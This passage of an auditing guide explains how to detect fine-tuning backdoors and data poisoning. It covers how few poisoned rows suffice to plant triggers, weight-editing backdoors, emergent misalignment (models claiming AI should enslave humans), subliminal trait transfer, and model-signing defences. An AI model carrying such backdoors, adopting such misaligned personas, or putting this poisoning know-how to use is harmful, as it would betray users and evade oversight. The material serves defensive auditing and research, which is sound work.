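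For small models, much of the benefit comes from generating text without the chat template. With β = 0, which leaves out the base model, Gemma 3 1B still scored 3.71, compared with 4.31 for full CDD. Comparing with the base model mattered more for Qwen3-32B, where it raised the score from 1.82 to 3.49. An auditor who lacks the base model can therefore still try sampling without the chat template, at least on a small model.

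CDD also recovered an unintended pattern in the training data. A fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared repeatedly in samples from all five false-fact topics, in roles including cake researcher, drug regulator and chemist. Claude Sonnet had written the synthetic training documents and kept reusing the name. For four of the topics, she appeared in 25 to 56% of the training documents and in 14 to 48% of CDD's samples.

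An auditor can infer from the name Dr. Rodriguez that the training data was probably synthetic, and perhaps which model wrote it. Because a recovered name may be invented, an auditor should not report every one as leaked personal data. An auditor also cannot estimate how common something was in the training data from how often CDD produces it. For the cake-baking topic, Dr. Rodriguez appeared in only 0.5% of the training documents but in 49% of the samples.

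The researchers also trained Llama-3.2-1B on four existing datasets of reasoning questions. CDD received the top grade for every model trained on a single dataset without written reasoning, and it identified all four datasets in a model trained on a mixture of them. But each dataset has its own repeated question format, so this mixture is easier to recognise than a small amount of sensitive text among ordinary web pages. CDD correctly identified whether the data included written reasoning in only two of five cases.

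CDD needs the full next-token probabilities from both models. An auditor who has the weights can compute these probabilities, but most online services do not provide them.

### Finding substitute documents

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, take a different approach. Instead of recovering the training data, they search public text for documents that would train the base model to behave like the suspect. Their method, SELECT, relies on the fact that each training example pushes the weights in a particular direction:

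1. Have the suspect model label each public document. For a news classifier, the label would be a category such as sport.
2. Calculate the small change in weights, g(x), that training on each labelled document x would cause.
3. Choose the document whose change best matches the direction from the base model to the suspect model.
4. Add that change to a running total, then choose the next document so that the total matches as well as possible.
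5. Continue until the set is large enough.

Written as a formula, the method looks for a set of documents D that makes this sum large:

Σ_{x in D} g(x) · (θ_suspect − θ_base)

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights. The useful direction can change during training, so SELECT repeats the calculation at several points on the straight line between the two models' weights and combines the results. To save time, it uses only the last layer and compresses each g(x) to 4,096 numbers.

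The running total matters because the documents that match best individually tend to be near copies of one another. When the researchers chose documents by individual match alone, the resulting AG News classifier was worse than one trained on random documents.

In their main test, they chose 1,000 passages from 10,000 passages of Wikipedia and used them to train GPT-2 medium. The passages came from a different source from the true training data. These are the resulting accuracies:

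| Task | Random passages | SELECT | True training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, four news categories | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| DBPedia, fourteen categories | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| IMDB, positive or negative review | 55% | 64% | 81% |

The method also helped with ordinary text prediction. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity was 3.31 with random documents, 2.30 with those chosen by SELECT, and 2.01 with the true data. For the 1-billion-parameter version, choosing the documents with the lowest perplexity did almost as well as SELECT.

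A substitute dataset can train a similar model without resembling the original documents. On AG News, the distance in meaning between the chosen and true documents was 1.07 for SELECT and 1.11 for random passages, a small improvement compared with the rise in accuracy. In a separate check that replaced the chosen documents with true ones, the distance fell to about 0.69. An auditor could use the chosen documents to understand what the training taught the model, but should not present them as the training data.

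The evidence would be more direct if the public collection contained the true data. Morris and colleagues added the true data to their pool in amounts from about 10 to 90% of the total. As that share increased, the documents SELECT chose became closer to the true ones, so the method may help an auditor locate a leaked or public training set. But a higher share also makes true documents more likely to be chosen by chance, so the auditor should compare the result with random selection.

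### Testing for a particular record

An auditor may already suspect, for example, that the trainer used the company's customer records without permission. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The auditor calculates a score for the record and reports a match if the score is above a threshold.

The simplest score for whether a record was in the training data is how well the suspect model predicts it. But any model predicts some records well, such as a standard legal notice. Comparing the suspect model with its base helps remove this effect. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) brings together fifteen membership tests for LoRA fine-tunes and improves six established ones by comparing against the pre-trained model.

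*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) also uses the base model, but looks only at tokens that the suspect model fails to predict. During training, the push on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is therefore 9.5 times as large when p is 0.05 as when p is 0.9. Training on a record has most effect on the tokens to which the model gives low probability, and may raise their probabilities without making them the model's top prediction.

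Their test, EZ-MIA, runs the record once through each model. At every token where the suspect model's first choice is wrong, it calculates:

δ = log p_suspect(correct token) − log p_base(correct token)

It then adds up the positive values to get P, adds up the sizes of the negative ones to get N, and uses P / N as the score. If the values at five such tokens are +0.9, +0.6, −0.3, +0.3 and −0.3, then P is 1.8, N is 0.6 and the score is 3. A high score means fine-tuning made most of the difficult tokens in the record more likely.

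The researchers tested this on 10,000 training records and 10,000 records from the same source that were not in the training data. The next table gives the results for XSum, a collection of news articles. The true positive rate is the share of training records that the test correctly flags when the threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 1% or 0.1% of the other records.

| Training | Base model | True positive rate at 1% false alarms | At 0.1% false alarms | AUC |
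|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | GPT-2 | 82.6% | 33.1% | 0.993 |
| Full | GPT-2-XL | 98.6% | 96.1% | 0.998 |
| Full | Llama-2 7B | 99.0% | 98.1% | 0.999 |
| LoRA | GPT-2 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.553 |
| LoRA | GPT-2-XL | 7.7% | 1.1% | 0.835 |
| LoRA | Llama-2 7B | 17.6% | 4.3% | 0.840 |

The AUC alone would be misleading. On the LoRA version of Llama-2, the test has a respectable AUC of 0.84 but misses more than four in five training records at a 1% false positive rate. It is close to useless on the LoRA version of GPT-2.

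LoRA doesn't always protect the data this well. At the same false positive rate, EZ-MIA identified 46.7% of the training records for the LoRA version of Llama-2 on AG News, another news dataset, and 9.4% on text from Wikipedia. All the LoRA models had rank 16 and the same scaling, so we don't know how other settings would affect these figures.

False alarms matter most when few of the records are likely to be in the training data. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 customer records, of which the trainer used 100. With the XSum figures for the LoRA version of Llama-2 and a 1% false positive rate, the auditor would flag about 18 of the 100 records used in training and 99 of the others, so most of the flags would be wrong. With the fully fine-tuned version and a 0.1% rate, the auditor would flag about 98 of the 100 and 10 of the others.

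To set the threshold, the auditor needs similar records that are known not to have been in the training data. Customer records that never left the company would be suitable. Newer records might not be, because they may mention different products or events, and the test could then detect that difference instead of membership. Ilić and colleagues warn that such differences explain many apparent successes of membership tests on large pre-trained models.

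The auditor should also compare records of similar length. In one test, the records wrongly flagged as training data averaged 94 tokens, while records outside the training data averaged 363. The training records that the test missed were longer than average. Repeated training makes detection easier, but a single pass can be enough. In a separate test of a fully fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, 54.1% of training records were detected after one pass and 90.2% after three, at a false positive rate of 1%.

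### Testing for a whole dataset

An auditor may care less about any one record than about whether the trainer used a particular dataset. Rane describes dataset inference as combining many weak signals from individual records to answer that question.

The XSum figures show why this can work. If an auditor tests 500 records from the dataset against the LoRA version of Llama-2, with a threshold set for 1% false alarms, about 88 should exceed it if the trainer used them and about 5 if not. No single flag is reliable, but the two totals are easy to tell apart. Even the LoRA version of GPT-2 might give a usable result with 10,000 records, because the expected totals are 150 and 100, and the lower one typically varies by only about 10 by chance. This calculation assumes the records are independent.

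A consistent difference between the suspected dataset and the comparison set does not average out when records are combined. If the suspected records are slightly shorter, or slightly closer to the model's subject, each added record makes that bias look more like evidence of training. The comparison set therefore has to come from the same source as the suspected records. A company could divide its records at random, give one part to a contractor and keep the other, then compare the two if it later suspects that the contractor trained a model on the part it received.

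An auditor can also train new models on the suspected dataset and compare them with the suspect model. Rane tested this with two adapters for each of the 18 datasets described earlier. A classifier given one adapter per dataset identified the dataset behind the other adapter every time from weights or activations, and 94% of the time from outputs. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. When Rane added a third adapter for each dataset, trained on a newly drawn sample of its text, accuracy was at least 98% for all three kinds of evidence.

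Weight statistics were therefore very good at recognising a familiar dataset, even though they could not reliably identify the subject of an unfamiliar one. But the classifier chose from a list that always included the right dataset, and Rane had trained every adapter with the same settings. An auditor usually doesn't know the exact settings used to train the suspect model, and the right dataset may not be on the list.

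### What the auditor can write

An audit report's wording should match the level of detail the method can support. The numbers below are examples that an auditor would replace with measured values.

| Evidence | Wording the auditor can defend | Claim to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Subject classifier | "Of the five subjects compared, medicine fits the model's answers best. On known adapters, the classifier was right 64% of the time." | "The training data was medical." |
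| ADL or Diff Mining | "On unrelated text, the model favours baking words more than its base does. Harmless fine-tunes of the same base do not." | "The trainer used a baking dataset." |
| CDD | "The model produced this sentence in 12 of 50 samples, and it matches a sentence in document X." | "Document X made up 24% of the training data." |
| SELECT | "Training the base model on these public documents gives it similar abilities to the suspect model." | "The trainer used these documents." |
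| Membership inference | "This record scores higher than 99.9% of similar records that the trainer never had." | "There is a 99.9% chance that this record was in the training data." |
| Dataset inference | "88 of 500 records from dataset X exceed the threshold, compared with 5 of 500 similar records that the trainer never had." | "The trainer used all of dataset X." |
| No trace found | "These tests found no sign of customer records. They detected such records in a trial model when they made up 10% of its data, but not 1%." | "The training data contains no customer records." |

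To get the figures in the last row, the auditor would train a few models on the same base, with known amounts of similar records mixed into ordinary data, and apply the tests to each. Without this step, the auditor can name the tests and report that they found nothing, but can't say how much customer data they would have missed.

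## Reviewing the training data when it is available

If the trainer supplies the training data, the auditor can read it instead of inferring it from the model. The data is arguably the best evidence in an audit, because a poisoned row usually contains both the trigger and the behaviour it causes. Methods that start from the weights often recover only part of the trigger or part of the behaviour.

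An auditor who has the data can also repeat the training. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a post by a software security company, compares models to a famous tampered compiler that secretly added a backdoor to the programs it built. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that engineers can catch such a compiler by rebuilding the program independently, and that the equivalent for a model is retraining it from verified data. The two sets of weights won't match exactly because training runs vary randomly, so the auditor would have to compare the models' behaviour. If only the suspect model misbehaves, the cause probably isn't in the supplied data. But if the backdoor is in the data, retraining will reproduce it, so somebody still has to review the rows.

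Some attacks leave no trace in the training data because they involve no training. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes one called Lazarus, which edits the weights directly. Microsoft's researchers altered fewer than ten neurons that rarely activate, and in one example a change of date made an agent download and run an attacker's code. The attacker needs write access to the weights, perhaps through a compromised account or storage system, so an honest trainer could supply a complete and harmless dataset for a model that someone else has backdoored. The provenance checks cover the separate risk that a dishonest trainer supplies the wrong dataset.

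### How few poisoned rows are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the share of the training data that an attacker controls. Researchers used to measure poisoning by that share.

Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

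The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to an auditor's situation. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 rows had little effect on the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned rows. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. A trainer's assurance that outsiders wrote only 0.1% of the data therefore offers little reassurance, because 0.1% of 250,000 rows is still 250 rows.

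The study covers only a few simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex ones, such as an agent misusing its tools, may need more data. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

The number needed can be much lower than 250. Lelle, whose adapters classify prompt injections, added different numbers of poisoned rows to the 546 clean ones:

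| Poisoned rows | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 15 | 31% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 23 | 92% |
| 25 | 100% |

The figures for 10 and 25 rows come from one run each, and the others are averages of three. Accuracy on clean prompts stayed at about 95% throughout.

The minimum number of poisoned rows an attack needs varies with the setup. On a 7-billion-parameter model, attacks succeeded 58% of the time with five poisoned rows and nearly always with about 15. When Lelle reduced the adapter's rank from 16 to 8 on the smaller model, 25 rows gave a success rate of only 53%. A longer trigger made mostly of common words reached 79% with 25 rows. The number of passes over the data probably matters as well. Lelle's runs took 200 steps of 16 rows each, so with 25 poisoned rows, the model saw every row between five and six times.

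Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, gave a cheaper demonstration in 2026. According to her post, quoted in Developpez.com's *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, she first fine-tuned a model to change how it wrote JavaScript variable names. The model used the new style even when told to use the old one, so she then built what she calls a real backdoor. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that ten training examples were enough to make the model reliably write code that an attacker could exploit to run commands. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

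Neither article names the model, mentions a trigger, or gives the amount of clean data or a success rate, so her result is hard to compare with the others. Her finding that larger models were easier to poison does fit Lelle's results on two model sizes. None of this shows that poisoning is common. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model.

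### What a random sample can miss

If an auditor reads n rows at random from a dataset of N rows, k of which are poisoned, the chance of reading at least one poisoned row is approximately:

P = 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

If an auditor reads 500 of 10,000 rows, chosen at random, each poisoned row has a 5% chance of being in the sample. If ten rows are poisoned, the chance of missing all of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the auditor has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one.

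| Rows in dataset | Poisoned rows | Chance of seeing one in 500 rows | Rows to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 40% | 2,600 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 72% | 1,100 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 5% | 26,000 |
| 100,000 | 25 | 12% | 11,300 |
| 100,000 | 250 | 71% | 1,200 |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every poisoned row on sight. If the auditor notices only half of the poisoned rows, the chance in the top row of the table falls from 40% to 22%. Vulnerable code is especially easy to overlook because it can look like any other code.

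If an auditor reads 500 randomly chosen rows and finds nothing, up to about 0.6% of the dataset could still be poisoned, at 95% confidence. In a dataset of 10,000 rows, that is 60 rows, more than twice as many as Lelle needed. A random sample is good for learning what normal rows look like and for spotting widespread problems. To find a small number of planted rows, the auditor has to search for the features that make them work.

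### Searching the dataset

The auditor should begin with the manifest, the trainer's list of data files. The files, hashes, row counts and sources should match it. If the manifest lists 10,000 rows and the file has 10,025, the extra 25 need an explanation, even though a difference that small is often a clerical error.

Some datasets contain links instead of the data itself. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a non-profit that publishes security standards, cites LAION-400M, an image dataset stored as web addresses. The owner of an address can change its content after a review, so the auditor needs the copy that the trainer downloaded and a hash for each entry.

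Duplicates are worth checking next because an exact copy gives a row more influence on training, much like an extra pass over it. Near copies with different answers can be even more informative. Lelle made the poisoned rows from prompt injections that also stayed in the clean data, so each poisoned row had a near copy with the opposite label. The poisoned SilentCall conversations also had clean counterparts.

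One way to find such pairs is to break each prompt into overlapping five-word sequences and measure how many the prompts share. The similarity of two prompts is the number of sequences they share divided by the total number of distinct sequences across the two. A 30-word prompt has 26 sequences. Adding Lelle's five-word trigger at the start creates five more, so the original and modified prompts have a similarity of 26/31, or 0.84. Unrelated prompts usually score close to zero. An attacker can evade this search by writing new prompts for the poisoned rows instead of copying old ones.

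An attacker will find it harder to avoid a link between the trigger and the behaviour, because the model has to learn that link. The auditor can list every word and short phrase that appears in at least a few rows, and check whether nearly all the rows containing each one have the same kind of answer. If 60% of a classifier's rows are labelled "benign", ten unrelated rows will all have that label about 0.6% of the time, and 25 unrelated rows will all have it about three times in a million.

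A large dataset contains so many phrases that some will pass this test by chance. Among 50,000 phrases that each appear in ten rows, about 300 would have only "benign" rows even if nobody had tampered with the data. The auditor should therefore treat the results as candidates to inspect, starting with phrases that have no obvious connection to the task.

For longer answers, the auditor has to decide which answers count as the same kind. In Khilar's capital-cities data, the useful property is whether the answer agrees with the user's wrong suggestion. The search also has to cover phrases of several lengths, because "Quartz ledger:" always occurs with agreement but "ledger" alone does not.

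A trigger can also be a situation, with no fixed phrase to search for. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a test of five open-weight models by the security company AISLE, describes a backdoor that added a malicious payload whenever a user asked for changes to the Linux kernel. The models behaved normally on every other task in the test. The Developpez.com article mentions another researcher, David Kaplan, who built a model to email data out when someone used it for drug discovery. To look for such triggers, the auditor can group the rows by topic, programming language, file path or date, and compare each group's answers with the rest.

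To find answers that don't fit their prompts, the auditor can use the base model to calculate the average log-probability of each answer, then read the least likely ones. A row that gives Quito as the capital of Peru should score low. Misspellings, unusual subjects and anything the base model doesn't know will also score low, so it helps to compare each row only with others from the same source. The auditor can also have a second model answer the prompts and read the rows where its answers disagree with those in the training data.

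Links, commands and credentials are easier to search for. The auditor can list every web domain in the answers by frequency and read the rows that contain the rare ones. The auditor can also search for long encoded strings, passwords, access keys and shell commands. A search for shell commands would find SilentCall's upload command. Real credentials are a problem even if the trainer meant no harm, because the fine-tuned model may repeat them to users. Vulnerable code might match none of these patterns, so the auditor should also run an ordinary code scanner over any code in the answers.

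Many datasets contain rows written by another language model. Repetition can reveal these rows, as when the fictional Dr. Elena Rodriguez kept appearing in the false-fact datasets. For each batch, the auditor should ask which model wrote it, what instructions that model had, and how the trainer filtered the results.

The auditor also needs to know who could change the dataset. OWASP recommends giving people only the access they need, keeping training data in separate areas, and logging changes to catch suspicious ones, such as edits outside office hours. Souly and colleagues point out that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

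A record of who supplied each row makes every other search more effective. Suppose ten poisoned rows in a dataset of 10,000 all came from one contractor who wrote 200 rows. Reading those 200 takes less time than reading 500 random rows, and is certain to include all ten.

Even a complete search can miss text that teaches a model a hidden behaviour. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who made a model learn the response to a secret prompt without putting either in the training data. They used an optimisation method to construct other text that had the same effect. A dataset can also cause harm in less deliberate ways, even when every row looks acceptable.

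### Harmless rows that weaken refusals

A model can become more willing to help with harmful requests after training on data that contains none. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to roughly 30% of harmful requests, up from about 5%, and Llama-2 did so for about 16%, up from under 1%.

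Both models are now old, but later work has supported the finding and made it more precise. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your "Safe" Data?*, looked for the ordinary rows that most damage a model's safety. Training a Llama-2 model on 100 selected rows made it comply with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with under 20% for 100 random rows. The selected rows were often lists or maths questions, which a reviewer would have little reason to remove.

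Training settings also affect safety. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) reports that a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps reduced unsafe answers from 16% to about 5%. An auditor should therefore treat weaker refusals as a common but variable risk of fine-tuning, and should not assume that a newer base model is immune.

Reading the rows more carefully would not have exposed this risk, so the auditor needs to ask the trainer how often the model refused harmful requests before and after training. It also helps to ask whether the data included any refusals. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, the data included a harmful request with a refusal for every poisoned row, and the models still refused when the trigger was absent.

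### Narrow rows with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is a change in a model's general behaviour after training on a narrow kind of bad example. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

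The researchers chose the eight questions partly because they brought out the effect, so 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. In a control experiment, the user in each training example asked for insecure code for a security class. The answers were just as flawed, but the model did not become broadly misaligned. The effect seems to depend on what the answer implies about the speaker's intentions, so a scanner that looks only at the code would miss it.

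*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) found the same effect in models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and even a model with half a billion parameters was affected. A reviewer might reject bad medical advice in the training data but could easily underestimate the harm by expecting it to affect only medical questions.

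Harmless training examples can also cause bad behaviour. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for birds. On unrelated subjects, it then answered about 60% of the time as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance by calling the telegraph a recent invention. They trained another model to act like the protective Terminator of the later films. When a prompt set the year as 1984, the date of the first film, the model adopted the original character's murderous aims. No training example had shown that behaviour, so a search for a trigger paired with bad answers would have found nothing.

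It helps to ask what sort of person would give all the answers in the training data. If the answer is someone who hides security flaws from beginners, the auditor should expect problems outside coding. This question works less well for the Terminator model, because its training data describes a character with good intentions. The auditor should also ask whether the trainer tested the model on subjects that the data did not cover.

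### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning occurs when a model trained on another model's output picks up a trait that the output doesn't mention. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than numbers and simple punctuation, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The original model named owls as its favourite animal 12% of the time, and the fine-tuned copy did so more than 60% of the time. The cat model that fooled an investigator in the ADL study learned its preference in the same way.

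The trait can be harmful. When a misaligned model generated the numbers, the copy gave misaligned answers to some ordinary questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect depends heavily on the two models sharing a base. A simplified calculation shows why. Let d be the change in weights that gave the first model, the teacher, its trait. Let G be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, for whatever input the trainer uses. The teacher's outputs then differ from those of the shared base by approximately Gd. If a fresh copy of that base takes one small training step to match them, its weights change by:

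s = η GᵀG d

Here η is the learning rate. The dot product of s and d is η‖Gd‖², which cannot be negative, so the copy never moves away from the teacher's change, whether the input is about owls or numbers. If the two models have different bases, the gap between their outputs has many other causes, and the calculation doesn't apply. Real fine-tuning takes many steps on sampled text, so the calculation shows how a trait can pass between models but doesn't predict how strongly it will.

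The experiments mostly fitted this explanation, because numbers generated by one model generally had no such effect on a model with a different base. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did pass preferences to each other, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to a shared starting point. An auditor can't always tell from two models' names whether they share a starting point.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed subliminal learning. A trainer can use this finding when preparing data, but an auditor receives the model after training, when it is too late to change the data.

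Reading those numbers, however carefully, would not have exposed the preference for owls. An auditor would have found it by asking which model wrote the data, what that model had been trained or told to do, and whether it shared a base with the suspect model. If the data came from a modified version of the suspect's base, the auditor should test that version for unwanted traits as well.

### Flagging risky rows before training

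Because readers miss these effects, researchers have tried using models' internal activity to find rows that could cause them. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) look for directions in that activity that correspond to character traits. To find the direction for sycophancy, they instruct a model to be sycophantic in one set of answers and to avoid it in another, average the internal activity over each set, and subtract the second average from the first. They do the same for evil intent and hallucination (making up facts).

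The method can then score a training row by comparing its answer, y, with the answer that the base model would have given to the same prompt, y′:

score = [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v

Here x is the prompt, a is the average internal activity over the answer, and v is the trait direction scaled to length 1. A high score means the training answer shows more of the trait than the base model's own answer. The score compares the two answers because some prompts bring out a trait in any model, and training on a normal answer to such a prompt should change little.

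The average of these scores over a dataset predicted how strongly each trait would appear after training. Chen and colleagues also scored rows from a large collection of real chat conversations. Models trained on the highest-scoring rows showed more of the trait than models trained on random rows, even after a language model had removed the rows in which it detected the trait. Scoring therefore caught rows that the language model missed. For example, requests for romantic role-play tended to score highly for sycophancy.

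An auditor using this method has to name the traits in advance. A row that teaches a wrong capital city after "Quartz ledger:" may show no evil intent and may not stand out on the other traits either. Averages can also hide a small group of poisoned rows. If ten rows in 10,000 each score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.005, so the auditor should read the highest-scoring rows as well as check the average.

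He, Xia and Henderson use a different test to find rows that weaken refusals. They compare the direction in which each row would push the weights with the direction in which known harmful examples would. They found the damaging lists and maths questions this way. The test requires a suitable set of harmful examples. Because it is aimed at refusals, there is little reason to expect it to find other hidden behaviour.

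A language model can also run the whole review. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an agent that had the training data and the models from before and after fine-tuning. In more than 1,400 audits, covering eight kinds of attack and five harmless fine-tunes, the best version detected only 56% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, even with more evidence than most outside auditors receive. It could catch some attacks that hid harmful text in a cipher, which ordinary content filters had missed.

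An auditor can measure what a screening method misses by planting test rows in a copy of the dataset. These might include ten rows with a made-up trigger, ten with vulnerable code and ten with subtly bad advice. If the method finds all the bad advice but only two of the triggered rows, the auditor knows to search separately for triggers.

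## Provenance questions and how to check the answers

An auditor who has reviewed a dataset still needs to know whether the suspect model was trained on it, because a dishonest trainer can delete the poisoned rows and hand over the rest. Similarly, genuine test results may come from a different model file.

People who put provenance first argue that only a verifiable record of origin can connect the evidence to the model. Tests of weights and behaviour look for particular signs of an attack, and an attacker who knows the test can try to avoid those signs. Checking a signature works equally well however well a backdoor is hidden. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds that a forger has to compromise several systems at once, such as the one that builds the model and the one that issues signing identities. A good record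 also helps investigators trace a problem back to a dataset or a processing step.

The paper recommends what it calls the claimant model. The producer of a model signs statements about it, and the user first decides whether to trust that producer, then checks the signature. If a statement turns out to be false, the user knows whose statements to stop believing. This depends on identifying the producer correctly, and two attacks in 2026 succeeded because people didn't check the producer's identity.

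### Two cases of impersonation

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information, as openai/privacy-filter. The malicious copy mentioned earlier was called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to HiddenLayer, its description linked to OpenAI's real model card and differed from the original only where it told users to run the attackers' script.

The copy collected 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer found that 504 of them came from accounts whose names combined a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 from accounts whose names combined an adjective, a noun and four digits. The description and the popularity were both easy to fake. The attackers could not use OpenAI's account name, so checking the owner would have exposed the copy.

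The other case involved counterfeits of Qwen2, a family of models from Alibaba. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises an investigation by the company Pluto Security, which found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts in a campaign that began in September 2026. The attackers presented them as small test models, apparently hoping to reach people who run models on servers with graphics processors.

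The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model. Its code installed a cryptocurrency miner if the user allowed it to run. Hugging Face and the Chinese site ModelScope removed the accounts behind the first wave, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. Pluto estimated that the main wallet had received about $5,000, and warned that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers.

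A signature would have helped only if people expected one. When the genuine publisher doesn't sign its models, an unsigned copy looks no more suspicious than the original.

### How signing works

A SHA-256 hash can show that a file has changed, but not who published it. Someone who breaks into a website can replace both the file and the hash printed beside it. A digital signature solves this because the publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

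The main standard for models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced the software in April 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, described the file format two months later. It works as follows:

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template.
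2. The publisher puts the file names and hashes into one list, called a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model itself stays unchanged.
4. The auditor checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

In symbols, the manifest and signature are:

M = [(name₁, H(file₁)), (name₂, H(file₂)), …]

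s = Sign(private key, M)

H is the hash function. The auditor accepts the model only if s is a valid signature on M and every recomputed hash matches. Changing one letter of the chat template makes the check fail, even if the weights are identical.

Signing each file separately is less safe than signing the whole release, because an attacker could combine new weights with an old template and every signature would still be valid. Signing only the weights is worse, and *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that succeeds when publishers leave templates and settings unsigned. Signing the whole release and verifying it before use blocks that attack, but the paper reports that publishers rarely do this on open model sites.

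OMS also lets a user verify only some of the files, which is convenient when a repository offers the same model in several formats. The auditor has to check that the verified files include everything the software will load, and remove any file the manifest doesn't list.

A publisher can sign with an ordinary key or with Sigstore, a free signing service. *Sentry* (2025) explains that the signer logs in to Sigstore through an existing account, and Sigstore records the signer's identity and signature in a public log. Sigstore uses short-lived certificates, so the publisher has no long-term key for an attacker to steal.

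To verify a Sigstore signature, the auditor has to supply the expected signer's identity. The auditor should get this identity from the publisher's website or the contract, not from the suspect repository. An impersonator can sign under a different identity and list it in the repository, and a check against that identity would pass.

An attestation is a statement about a model, signed with the same method. CoSAI distinguishes statements about a file's integrity, how it was made, and its properties, such as a test score. Each one ends with the words "as attested by identity A", so it is only as reliable as A.

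### Eight questions for the trainer

| Question | Answer that counts as evidence | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which exact revision of the base model did you use? | The repository, the full commit identifier and a hash of each weight file | "It's built on Llama 3." |
| Who trained the model, and with what code? | A named person or company, the code's commit and a signed record of the run | "Our research team used standard tools." |
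| Which data did you use, in what version, and who could write to it? | A manifest with hashes, and the access list for the storage | "A curated proprietary dataset." |
| Which other models generated data? | Each model's name and revision, its instructions and the rows it wrote | "Some of the data is synthetic." |
| What did you merge, quantise or convert afterwards? | The commands, tool versions and hashes before and after each step | "It's the same model, just smaller." |
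| Who can replace the files after approval? | A list of accounts with write access, and delivery by hash | "We'd tell you about any major update." |
| Which tests did you run, and on which hash? | Results with the model's hash, the test set, the settings and the raw answers | "It passed our safety evaluation." |
| How do people report problems, and how do you withdraw a version? | A security contact, and a past or sample notice listing the affected hashes | "We'd take the model down." |

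Small teams often keep poor records, so missing information doesn't prove bad intent. If a team doesn't know an answer, saying so is more useful to an auditor than giving a confident answer that nobody can check.

### 1. Which exact revision of the base model?

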